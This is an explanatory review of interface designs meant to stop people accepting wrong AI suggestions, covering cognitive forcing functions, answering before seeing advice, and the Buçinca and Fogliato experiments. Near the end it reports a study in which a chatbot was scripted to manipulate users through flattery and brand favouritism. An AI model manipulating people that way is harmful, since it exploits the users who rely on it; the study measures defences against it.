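# Interface interventions to stop AI errors reaching final outputs

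## How AI errors get into finished work, and how a remedy is measured

Many people now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems as advisers. The system proposes a diagnosis, a paragraph, a piece of code or an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. This arrangement depends on the person noticing when the proposal is wrong, and people often do not. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a court brief that lawyers filed with six citations to cases that did not exist. A large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, had made them up.

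An interface intervention changes the screen, the buttons or the order of steps in an AI system's interface, but leaves the model itself unchanged. One design asks people to answer a question themselves before they see the AI's advice, another shows the advice only when they request it, and a third colours the words most likely to be wrong. These changes usually require extra time or effort, and they can also lead people to reject correct advice, so counting the mistakes people caught is not enough to evaluate them.

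### One wrong suggestion, from the screen to the text

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, studied how AI suggestions enter a revised text. Students in a data science course at a US university wrote a short proposal for a data analysis. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One of the flawed suggestions offered a theory supporting the student's hypothesis, with references to publications that do not exist. It appeared in a list with the other seven, and a general notice on the page warned that AI content can include mistakes. If the student accepted the suggestion, the model rewrote the draft to incorporate it. The invented references then looked like any others in the proposal, and a reader would have had to look them up to discover that they were fake.

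An interface can act at three moments on this path. Before the AI's answer appears, it can have the student write down what the draft lacks, so that the student forms an opinion before seeing the suggestion. Within the answer, it can mark the references as doubtful or show less text to copy. Before the student accepts a suggestion, it can require one more step. Tao and colleagues tested such a step by having 64 students write a short reason for every decision to accept or reject, while another 65 only made the decisions. The students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, and the others accepted 65%. For sound suggestions, the rates were 86% with reasons and 81% without, a difference that chance could explain.

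The requirement stopped many errors but still let two in five through. The students' reasons suggest why. Many who accepted a flawed suggestion wrote only a few words of general approval, such as "worth adding", and some gave the same stock phrase for rejecting all four flawed ones. A step that interrupts quick acceptance and is meant to make the person think before going on is called a *cognitive forcing function*, a term from medicine, where checklists serve this purpose. An interface can require people to type something, but it can't ensure that they think about it. Chen and Gero (2026) found the same limit in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. One of the six experimental chatbots they built on GPT-4o refused any request shorter than 20 words, and one participant got past it by adding long strings of repeated letters.

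Ordinary human review can catch many errors without special tools. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, since the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. This limits designs that rely on highlighting, because an omitted sentence leaves no words to highlight.

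### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI suggestion that is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. *Underreliance* means rejecting a suggestion that is right. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, so a study has to include both to measure it. All three terms describe behavior rather than trust, since someone who distrusts a system may still follow it to meet a deadline.

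Researchers have measured overreliance more often than underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance. This is a problem because the easiest way to make people accept fewer wrong suggestions is to make them suspicious of all suggestions, including correct ones. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) lists cognitive forcing functions among the interventions that reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

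A single combined score for appropriate reliance can mislead too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. Yet when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

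### Counting the errors that remain

For a task with two possible answers, such as "approve" or "refuse", three numbers settle how many final answers are wrong. Let p be the share of the AI's suggestions that are wrong, a the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, and r the share of right suggestions that people reject. The final error rate is

E = p·a + (1−p)·r

The first term counts the AI's errors that got through. The second counts errors that people introduced by turning down a right answer.

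In an invented example, the AI is wrong on 10 of every 100 items (*p* = 0.10). Without a remedy, people accept 60% of the wrong suggestions (*a* = 0.60) and reject 1% of the right ones (*r* = 0.01). A new interface lowers *a* to 0.40, which prevents 2 errors per 100 items. If it also raises *r* to 0.04, it adds 2.7 errors, so the finished work has 0.7 more errors per 100 items than before. At this value of *p* there are nine right suggestions for every wrong one, so a rise of one percentage point in *r* cancels a fall of nine points in *a*.

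| Per 100 items, p = 0.10 | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected | Final errors | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy (a = 0.6, r = 0.01) | 6.0 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 95.1 |
| Fewer wrong ones accepted (a = 0.4, r = 0.01) | 4.0 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 93.1 |
| Fewer wrong ones accepted, more right ones rejected (a = 0.4, r = 0.04) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 90.4 |
| Only more right ones rejected (a = 0.6, r = 0.032) | 6.0 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 93.1 |

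We cannot judge whether an intervention worked from agreement with the AI, as the last column shows. Agreement falls from 95.1% to 93.1% both when people accept fewer wrong suggestions and when they only reject more correct ones, but final errors are 4.9 per 100 in the first case and 8.9 in the second.

Agreement also fails to separate people who followed the AI from people who would have given the same answer alone, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. To separate them, an experimenter needs a *provisional answer*, which the person records before seeing the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 that use provisional answers, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. Relative AI reliance is how often the person ended up right when they were at first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often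 the person stayed right when they were at first right and the AI was wrong. However, asking for an answer first is itself one of the interventions under study. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 use a procedure of this sort, and their participants may have been more careful than people who see the advice at once.

When there are more than two possible answers, someone can reject a wrong suggestion and replace it with a different wrong answer. The formula needs another term for these cases, or it would count every rejected error as corrected. If h is the share of wrong suggestions replaced this way, then E = p·(a + h) + (1−p)·r. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) recorded such cases separately as "human error", because its participants chose from lists of about ten ingredients.

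The scheme fits free text less well, because a paragraph from a language model can have correct facts but faulty logic, and a user may keep only part of it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring acceptance of each component, or how much the text is edited between the draft and the final version. Even the writing experiment, which listed its suggestions separately, differs from the two-answer case, because a student who rejects a sound suggestion misses an improvement but does not add an error to the proposal.

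### The price in time

Suppose the new interface takes 30 extra seconds per item, or 50 minutes over 100 items. If r does not change, the extra time prevents 2 errors, at 25 minutes each. If r rises to 0.04, the result is worse despite the extra 50 minutes, so there is no time per prevented error to report. Twenty-five minutes is little time to spend preventing a wrong drug dose, but far too much for a clumsy adjective.

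The time needed to prevent one error also depends on how often the AI is wrong. With p = 0.02 and the same drop in a, the interface prevents 0.4 errors per 100 items, and preventing each one takes 125 minutes. A remedy that was worth the time with a poor model may not be worth it with a more accurate one, even if people respond to it in the same way.

Tao and colleagues' timings give a rough estimate of the time needed to keep out one flawed suggestion. Among students who did not accept all eight suggestions, the median time for the decisions was 120.5 seconds without written reasons and 296.6 seconds with them, a difference of about three minutes. Each student saw four flawed suggestions, and acceptance of these was 24 percentage points lower in the group that wrote reasons, so the requirement kept out about one flawed suggestion per student. The figure of three minutes per flaw is this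 low because half of the suggestions were flawed. If one in ten were flawed and students behaved the same way, it would be about fifteen minutes.

### Planted errors and simulated AIs

To calculate a, an experimenter has to know which suggestions are wrong and have enough of them to count. Waiting for a good model to make mistakes would take many hours of participants' time, so experimenters usually put deliberate mistakes, called *seeded errors*, into the AI output and count how often people detect them. Tao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write suggestions with specific flaws, then checked a sample of 152 suggestions by hand. All the deliberately flawed ones had the intended flaw, but five of the supposedly sound ones were also flawed. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests making advice artificially worse to test for overreliance, or artificially better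 to test for underreliance.

Some experimenters use no AI model at all. Buçinca and colleagues controlled the type and frequency of errors by writing a *simulated AI*, a program with fixed outputs that identified the right ingredient in a photographed meal 75% of the time. Raees and Papangelis found simulated systems in 7 of their 22 experiments. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, instead collected real answers from GPT-4o mini in advance and showed every participant four right ones and four wrong ones.

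In all of these designs, the researchers choose p, so it is not evidence of how often a current system is wrong. Anyone applying the results has to substitute the error rate of the system they use. The acceptance rate a carries over to other settings better than p does, but not fully. People who encounter a flaw in every second suggestion have more reason to stay alert than people who encounter one in fifty, so the experiments may well understate how easily a rare error gets through. Seeded errors can also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

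### What the model's own probabilities mean

Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of the errors, so an interface that marks doubtful passages has to estimate where they are. One way to do this is to use the probabilities the model computes as it generates text. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the *generation probability* is the one it assigned to the token it produced.

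A model writing the sentence "The bridge opened in 1936" might produce the year as two tokens, "19" with a probability of 0.9 and "36" with 0.4. Villavicencio and colleagues combine such values into one uncertainty score per word by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, converting the average back into a probability, and subtracting it from 1. In this example the converted average is 0.6, so "1936" gets an uncertainty of 40%, and the interface could shade it red. The score measures uncertainty about the choice of tokens, not whether the sentence is true, so "opened" might also score as uncertain just because "was completed" would have worked as well.

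A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Either kind of number is useful only if it is well *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. A model that gives 60% confidence to each of a hundred dates is well calibrated at that level if sixty are correct, and overconfident if only thirty are. Villavicencio and colleagues note that current methods often remain overconfident on wrong answers, and a high number beside a wrong answer gives the reader another reason to accept it.

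### Workload and liking

People abandon or work around tools they dislike, so most experiments also ask participants for their opinions. Participants usually rate statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Buçinca and colleagues used one statement each for wanting to use the system frequently, trusting its suggestions, finding the task difficult and finding the system complex.

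Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Respondents rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success at the task, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. *Personnel's Health Surveillance at Work* describes the original scoring, in which respondents also compare the six dimensions in all 15 possible pairs, and their choices determine the weight of each. The simpler "raw" version drops the weights and, according to *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, has become much more common. Chen and Gero averaged five of the dimensions and left out time pressure. Workload scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

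Users' ratings do not replace a record of their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own account of how far they relied on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), leaving about four fifths of the variation unexplained. Chen and Gero's 24 participants felt more ownership of their text with all six experimental chatbots than with an ordinary one, but they also reported more workload and took longer. They spent 3.15 minutes per short text with the ordinary chatbot and 3.41 minutes more with the 20-word minimum. With all six, they took longer on average than when writing without AI. The experiment did not count AI errors, so it does not show whether the extra time kept any out of the text.

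## Three forcing functions in a meal-planning experiment

Doctors were looking for ways to interrupt hasty judgement long before anyone built them into AI interfaces. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry proposed that emergency doctors learn to monitor their own reasoning and deliberately check it where they know it tends to go wrong. He described universal, generic and specific strategies, with the specific ones aimed at known pitfalls. For example, a doctor who finds a broken bone on an X-ray may stop looking and miss a second injury. One strategy is to search again after a first finding.

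Ten years later, *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) placed these habits in a wider family of forcing functions, which differ in how much choice they leave. At the strict end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solution from its wards so that nobody there can give it by mistake. Checklists leave more to the doctor, as does a rule to exclude the worst possible diagnosis before accepting a milder one. The review also describes planned time-outs in the operating room as a way of slowing down, and mentions emergency physicians who examine the patient before reading the nurse's notes so that another person's opinion does not shape their own.

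The evidence for these methods was uneven. Checklists had reduced surgical deaths and catheter infections, but Croskerry and colleagues had no published example for several other methods, including the rule about the worst case.

Teaching the habits may not be enough. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled trial with 191 medical students in Canada. A 90-minute seminar taught 145 of them to recognise and counter two biases, while the other 46 had the time for private study. In an exam about three weeks later, some cases had a second diagnosis that was easy to miss, and 52% of the trained students searched for it, compared with 48% of the untrained students. In other cases the right diagnosis was uncommon, and 45% of each group found it. The trial was not randomised and was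 too small to reliably detect differences much below 20 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

A taught strategy works only if the doctor remembers to use it. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues instead built checks into the moment of decision for people receiving AI advice. They cite the trial by Sherbino and colleagues as evidence that such checks work better than education. But that trial shows only that one course failed, because no group in it used a check at the moment of decision.

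### Why an explanation might not be enough

The experiment is based on *dual-process theory* in psychology, which distinguishes two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on shortcuts, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. Shortcuts work well for most everyday decisions and make up much of an expert's skill, but they also produce predictable errors.

Designers of AI systems had hoped that explanations would help people catch wrong suggestions. This assumes that people read each explanation and think about whether it makes sense. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people mostly don't, because it takes too much effort. Instead, they form a general opinion of how competent the AI is and follow or ignore it on that basis. An explanation may then increase their trust regardless of its content. If this account is right, better explanations will not help much unless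 something also makes people think about them.

There are reasons to doubt that slower thinking is better thinking. Sherbino and colleagues cite another of their studies, in which doctors who took longer over a diagnosis were less accurate in both simple and complex cases. They also suggest that beginners may already be reasoning deliberately because they have not yet learned the shortcuts. If people lack the knowledge to judge a suggestion, slowing them down will not provide it.

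### The task and the simulated AI

Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and made two choices. They first picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, some of which were not on the plate. They then picked a replacement with few carbohydrates and a similar flavour, again from about ten options. Random guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1% of the time.

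The researchers chose food because ordinary people know something about it, whereas judges and doctors are expensive to recruit. To rank the replacements that the simulated AI would suggest, they took the flavour molecules of each ingredient from a database and computed the similarity of two ingredients, with sets of molecules A and B, as

F = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

F is the number of molecules the ingredients share, divided by the number found in either of them. The researchers then combined F with the carbohydrate reduction C using their harmonic mean, 2FC/(F + C), which is high only if both numbers are. In an invented example, a replacement with F = 0.5 that removes 90% of the carbohydrates scores 0.64, while one with F = 0.1 that removes 95% scores 0.18.

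On a quarter of the questions, the simulated AI failed to recognise the main carbohydrate source. It then suggested a substitute for the ingredient second highest in carbohydrates, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. Given a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, for example, it would miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. Anyone could spot these planted errors by comparing the photograph with the AI's list of recognised ingredients, so the errors were easier to check than an invented legal citation.

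### Six versions of the interface

The experiment compared six versions, or arms. One had no AI, two gave simple explanations and three added a forcing function.

| Arm | Category | What the participant saw |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Baseline | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | Simple explanation | At once, the ingredients the AI recognised and its four best replacements, each with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity |
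| Uncertainty | Simple explanation | The same, plus a sentence giving the AI's confidence as a percentage, shown only when the AI was unsure |
| On demand | Forcing function | A button that revealed the suggestion and explanation |
| Update | Forcing function | The photograph and lists first; after an initial decision, the suggestion and explanation, with a chance to change the decision |
| Wait | Forcing function | For 30 seconds, a message that the AI was processing the image; then the suggestion and explanation |

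All three forcing arms gave the same explanation as the explanation arm, so any difference in results should come from the added step. Buçinca and colleagues expected each step to work for a different reason. They thought people who had pressed a button to ask for advice would pay more attention to it, and they considered the button a light form of forcing. In the update arm, people recorded a provisional answer, and the researchers expected them to wonder why if the AI disagreed. During the 30-second wait, people could form their own answer and later check whether the AI's explanation supported it. The message shown during the wait falsely implied that the program was processing something.

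Some later accounts of the experiment describe steps it did not contain. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users had to consider explicitly why a suggestion might be wrong, but no arm asked for objections to the AI's suggestion. *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, mentions a checklist and a timer that keeps users from answering too quickly. No arm had a checklist, and the 30-second wait delayed the AI's advice rather than the user's answer. The results below are therefore not evidence for or against those designs.

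Each participant answered 26 questions in two blocks of 13, with a different version in each block. The first question in each block was practice and did not count. The AI was wrong on three of the remaining 12 in each block. The researchers recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded 49 who had mostly chosen ingredients that were not on the plate, and another 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper leaves out. This left 199 for the analysis.

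### What happened when the AI was wrong

The clearest results concern the first choice, finding the main source of carbohydrates.

| First choice | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: person made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| All questions: person chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

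People working without AI got about half of these difficult questions right, compared with only 8% for people shown a wrong suggestion and an explanation. The forcing functions raised this to 27%, recovering 19 of the 41 percentage points lost to the bad advice. Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% and the share of other mistakes stayed about the same, so most people who stopped following the AI chose the right ingredient rather than another wrong one.

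The effect also appears in the meals people chose. When the AI was wrong, their choices reduced carbohydrates by an average of about 3% with simple explanations, 11% with forcing functions and 24% without AI, so people clearly did best with no advice.

The results are weaker for the complete decision, which was correct only if the person chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people got both right 3% of the time with simple explanations and 9% with forcing functions. They followed the AI on both choices 30% of the time with simple explanations and 26% with forcing functions, a difference that chance could explain. The well-known drop in overreliance from 64% to 48% applies only to the first choice. Overreliance rates are lower for the complete decision because a person who accepted the AI's wrong ingredient but picked a different substitute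 is counted there as making another kind of mistake, not as overrelying.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which worked best. The analysis of wrong suggestions covered 663 decisions across the five arms with AI. At three decisions per block, that is about 44 blocks per arm, so one design could have been considerably better than another without the experiment detecting it.

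### Why the overall accuracy did not improve

Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that people would do better with forcing functions over all questions, including those where the AI was right, but they did not. The share of correct first choices was 56% with simple explanations and 57% with forcing functions.

Part of the reason is that the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those questions raises the total by less than 5 points. The standard error of each total is about 2 points, so even the full gain would have been hard to tell from chance.

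The observed gain was only 1 point, however, and this suggests that people also lost something when the AI was right. The paper does not report their accuracy on those questions, but the other figures give an estimate. If x is the share of correct first choices when the AI was right, then for simple explanations

0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75x = 0.56, so x = 0.72

and for forcing functions

0.25 × 0.27 + 0.75x = 0.57, so x = 0.67

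By this estimate, underreliance rose from 28% to 33%. Some of the increase may come from people in the on-demand arm who never pressed the button and so didn't reject anything, but the paper doesn't report how often they pressed it. In a block of 12 questions, the forcing functions added about 0.6 correct answers where the AI was wrong and removed about 0.45 where it was right.

This estimate is rough. It relies on rounded averages that the researchers had adjusted statistically, and the loss of 5 points could really be zero or twice as large. But it matters a lot for anyone who wants to use such a design with a better AI. If p is again the share of wrong suggestions and the two effects stay the same, forcing functions reduce the total number of errors only when

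0.19p > 0.05(1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 0.21. The simulated AI, wrong 25% of the time, was just on the favourable side. With an AI that is wrong on 10% of questions, the same behaviour would produce about 2.6 more errors per 100 questions than simple explanations. If correct advice lost nothing in reality, the forcing functions would help at any error rate. The experiment can't settle which of these is true, because it was designed to measure the gain on wrong suggestions.

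### Did people dislike the designs that worked?

A trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the summary of Buçinca and colleagues' paper suggests. They write there that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and many later authors repeat this as a general trade-off.

Participants gave their ratings after each block, and the averages for the categories were close.

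| Rating (1 to 5) | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only the complexity ratings differed significantly between simple explanations and forcing functions. People were slightly less keen to use the forcing designs and trusted the AI slightly less, but both differences could be due to chance. They did not find the task harder with a forcing function, and they preferred every AI version to having no AI. The complexity ratings may reflect how hard it was to find the answer, because the version without AI had the least on the screen but the highest average rating.

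Buçinca and colleagues base the trade-off on correlations instead. People who reported more trust in the AI, or a stronger wish to use it, tended to do worse on the questions where it was wrong. On those same questions, people who found the task harder tended to pick the right ingredient more often.

These correlations would appear even if the interface design had no effect on anyone's opinion. People who trust AI more will follow it more often when it is wrong. Participants also rated the AI after answering the questions, so those who had noticed that it overlooked the rice had good reason to give it a lower trust score, and they would also have done better. To show that effective designs cause dislike, an experiment has to find that people rate one design lower and also do better with it. In this experiment, the individual designs did not differ significantly on either measure.

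Later accounts of the experiment tend to state the finding more strongly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* says that people found the most effective interventions frustrating, but the experiment's questionnaire had no question about frustration. Communications of the ACM reports that participants disliked the interventions, but when asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, their average answer was 3.62, well above the middle of the scale.

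### People who enjoy effortful thinking

The evidence for a trade-off is stronger in one half of the participants. Buçinca and colleagues split the participants at the median score on four questions from *Need for Cognition*, a questionnaire that measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People with high scores tend to get more out of demanding software, so the researchers wanted to know whether the forcing functions mainly helped those already at an advantage. In the following table, an asterisk marks a significant difference between simple explanations and forcing functions.

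| From simple explanations to forcing functions | High Need for Cognition | Low Need for Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: correct first choice | 8% to 29%* | 9% to 26%* |
| AI wrong: followed the AI on the first choice | 77% to 57%* | 50% to 37% |
| AI wrong: both choices correct | 2% to 11%* | 3% to 6% |
| All questions: correct first choice | 66% to 68% | 45% to 44% |
| Trust the AI's suggestions | 3.89 to 3.56* | 3.93 to 3.93 |
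| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.75 to 3.44* | 3.73 to 3.86 |
| Found the system complex | 2.64 to 2.95* | 2.96 to 3.11 |

In the high-scoring half, the forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance, but these participants also trusted the AI less and were less keen to use the system. Their ratings fell by about a third of a point but stayed above the middle of the scale. The low-scoring half showed no significant change in any rating.

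It is less certain that the high-scoring half gained more. For the complete decision, it gained 9 percentage points and the other half gained 3, but for the first choice the gains were 21 and 17, a small difference. A significant result in one half and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the halves differ. That would require a direct comparison of the gains, which the paper doesn't report.

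The half of participants who scored higher on enjoying thinking also followed the wrong advice more often than the lower-scoring half, 77% against 50% with simple explanations. But the lower-scoring half were no better at finding the right ingredient, and they made other mistakes far more often, at 38% against 16%. They may have paid less attention to everything, including the AI.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving people with low scores a stricter version of the forcing functions, since they did not mind the ones in the experiment. This might close the gap. They also propose interrupting people only when the system predicts, based partly on the AI's own uncertainty, that doing so would improve the decision. They tested neither idea in this experiment. Interrupting only on doubtful questions would avoid much of the loss on correct advice, but only if the system could identify those questions.

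### The cost of waiting

The paper reports an average of 15 minutes for the whole study but gives no times for the separate arms. In the wait arm, advice was delayed by at least 30 seconds on each of 13 questions, or 6.5 minutes per block, which is a large part of a 15-minute study. The extra time was probably somewhat shorter, because people might have spent some of the wait on the photograph anyway.

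Suppose the wait worked as well as the average forcing function. Over 100 questions, people would spend 50 minutes waiting. The AI would be wrong on 25 of them, and if overreliance fell from 64% to 48%, people would accept 4 fewer wrong suggestions, which is 12.5 minutes of waiting for each one avoided. That might be reasonable for a medical decision. But correct first choices rose by only about 1 in 100, and possibly not at all, so each additional correct answer would require at least 50 minutes of waiting.

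How the other two designs affect the time people take cannot be estimated even this roughly. One requires time to make a provisional decision and reconsider it, while in the other, a person who never presses the button may finish sooner than one who reads every explanation.

### How far the results carry

The participants were crowd workers who earned $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each of three batches. They used each design for a few minutes, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The experiment was too short to show whether people who handle the same kind of case all day would get used to an interruption and click through it, or whether they would learn what kinds of error the AI makes.

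Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single, non-critical task, but they expect the results to hold more widely because even experts use mental shortcuts when making important decisions. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that professionals in healthcare or law may tolerate such friction more readily, while ordinary users typically abandon systems that demand effort. This is his opinion, which the meal experiment did not test, as it included no doctors or lawyers and did not let participants switch to a simpler version.

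*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) mentions a later study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatric patients. They failed most clearly among people with low Need for Cognition.

In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used scripted manipulation, such as flattery and favouring a brand. Without help, people went along with 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to type a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. A second forcing design, which combined a briefing beforehand with required responses, did not significantly reduce compliance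 either. Going along with a manipulative recommendation is different from accepting a factual error, and with about 30 people per group the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, there was no sign that typing a response added anything to the warning, and in a long conversation each required response competes with the task for attention.

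## Answering before seeing the AI's advice

People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues included this design but was too small to measure its effect separately from that of the other designs. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested only the order of answering and seeing the AI's advice, with specialists doing a task close to their daily work.

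### Anchoring and commitment

Answering first is meant to prevent *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a number or opinion one has been shown and adjust it too little. Suppose an AI marks an enlarged heart on a dog's X-ray before the radiologist has looked at it. She checks the heart first, expecting to find something, and because of the mark she reads a borderline outline as enlarged. Without the mark she might have called it normal. If she has to record her answer before the mark appears, the AI can't influence that answer.

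But her own answer can then become an anchor. If she has recorded "normal" and the AI now marks an enlarged heart, she has to reopen a case she considered finished, recall the details and accept that she was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on several forms of *commitment* to a first answer that make people resist this. People are reluctant to give up something they have put effort into, look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and tend to regret a reversed decision more, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

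People agree with the AI less when they anchor less on its advice or are more committed to their own initial answer. Weaker anchoring helps when the AI is wrong, while stronger commitment does harm when the AI is right.

### An experiment with veterinary radiologists

Nineteen radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each reviewed 40 X-ray images of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present in each image. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight answered first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers.

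The AI was a real model that Mars was considering using, and the researchers did not plant its errors. It averaged the estimates of eight neural networks, gave a confidence for every finding, and put a red triangle, or flag, beside those at 60% or higher. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously labelled the image reported it. The AI was wrong on 6% of the findings by this standard. The researchers deliberately picked many images on which the earlier radiologists disagreed, so the AI's error rate on ordinary images may be different, and a participant who went against the majority was not necessarily mistaken.

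| | AI shown at once | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Radiologist reported a finding the AI had not flagged | 7% | 8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (clearer findings only) | 38% | 34% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |

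The "clearer findings" are those where the lead radiologist's classification suggested that experts would rarely disagree, so the majority vote is most reliable for them. The accuracy figures look high because only 7% of the findings were present. Answering "no" to everything would have scored 93%, more than either group.

The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and the difference of 2 points in overall agreement was statistically significant. They followed wrong advice less often, but they also followed right advice less often. In the notation introduced earlier, *a* fell from 0.38 to 0.34 and *r* rose from 0.04 to 0.06. If these differences are real, answering first reduces the total number of errors only when

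0.04p > 0.02(1 − p)

which requires the AI to be wrong more than a third of the time. With an AI that is wrong on 6% of findings, the same behaviour would produce 7.7 errors per 100 findings instead of 6.0. The standard errors are about 1 point for right advice and 2 to 4 points for wrong advice, however, so both differences could be due to chance. The experiment gives no sign that answering first improved the diagnoses, but it can't establish that it made them worse.

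### Evidence for each mechanism

Anchoring is easiest to see near the 60% threshold. A finding with an AI confidence of 58% is almost as likely to be present as one with 62%, but only the second is marked with a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. This second group made nearly all their decisions before any triangle appeared, so most of their increase must have another cause, such as findings above the threshold being easier to see. The 13-point difference between the two groups' increases is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect than the first group's full 28-point increase.

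This effect came mostly from findings that were not urgent. When the AI flagged one of these, 76% of radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding, compared with 65% of those who answered first. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. They compared urgent and non-urgent findings only after seeing the main results, so the difference is tentative until another experiment tests it.

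The eight radiologists who answered first rarely revised their answers, which is evidence that answering first committed them to those answers. They made 10,560 decisions and changed 70, about 5% of the cases in which the AI disagreed with them. Their final answers were almost the same as they would have been without AI.

Radiologists who answered first often had good reason to ignore the AI. The reported rates allow a rough count. The AI flagged about 144 of the 1,320 findings in the experiment, and only 52% of its flags were right. A radiologist who answered first rejected about 50 flags on average but missed only about 15 of the findings that were really present, so at least 35 of the rejected flags were false alarms.

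The same radiologists did much worse with findings they had reported but the AI had not flagged. Each reported about 94 of these. The AI had missed only about 16 real findings, so at least 78 of the 94 were wrong by the majority vote. Together, the eight radiologists withdrew just 18 such findings after seeing the AI's output. Commitment to their first answers may be part of the reason. But those who saw the AI's output from the start reported nearly as many unflagged findings, so the order of the steps explains little of the problem, and a missing triangle is easy to overlook in either order.

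These counts may also explain why accuracy hardly differed between the groups. Showing the AI's flags from the start mainly made radiologists accept more of them, and nearly half of the flags were wrong.

### Time, second opinions and usefulness

Fogliato and colleagues expected that giving a provisional answer would slow the radiologists down substantially, but report that it did not. The average time per image was 189 seconds in one group and 191 in the other, with medians of 152 and 139. Their wording leaves unclear which figure belongs to which group, but this matters little because the standard errors of the averages were 22 and 36 seconds, so the true difference could be more than a minute in either direction. The fastest participant averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six, so 19 people are too few to measure how much time the extra step adds, or to establish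 that it adds none.

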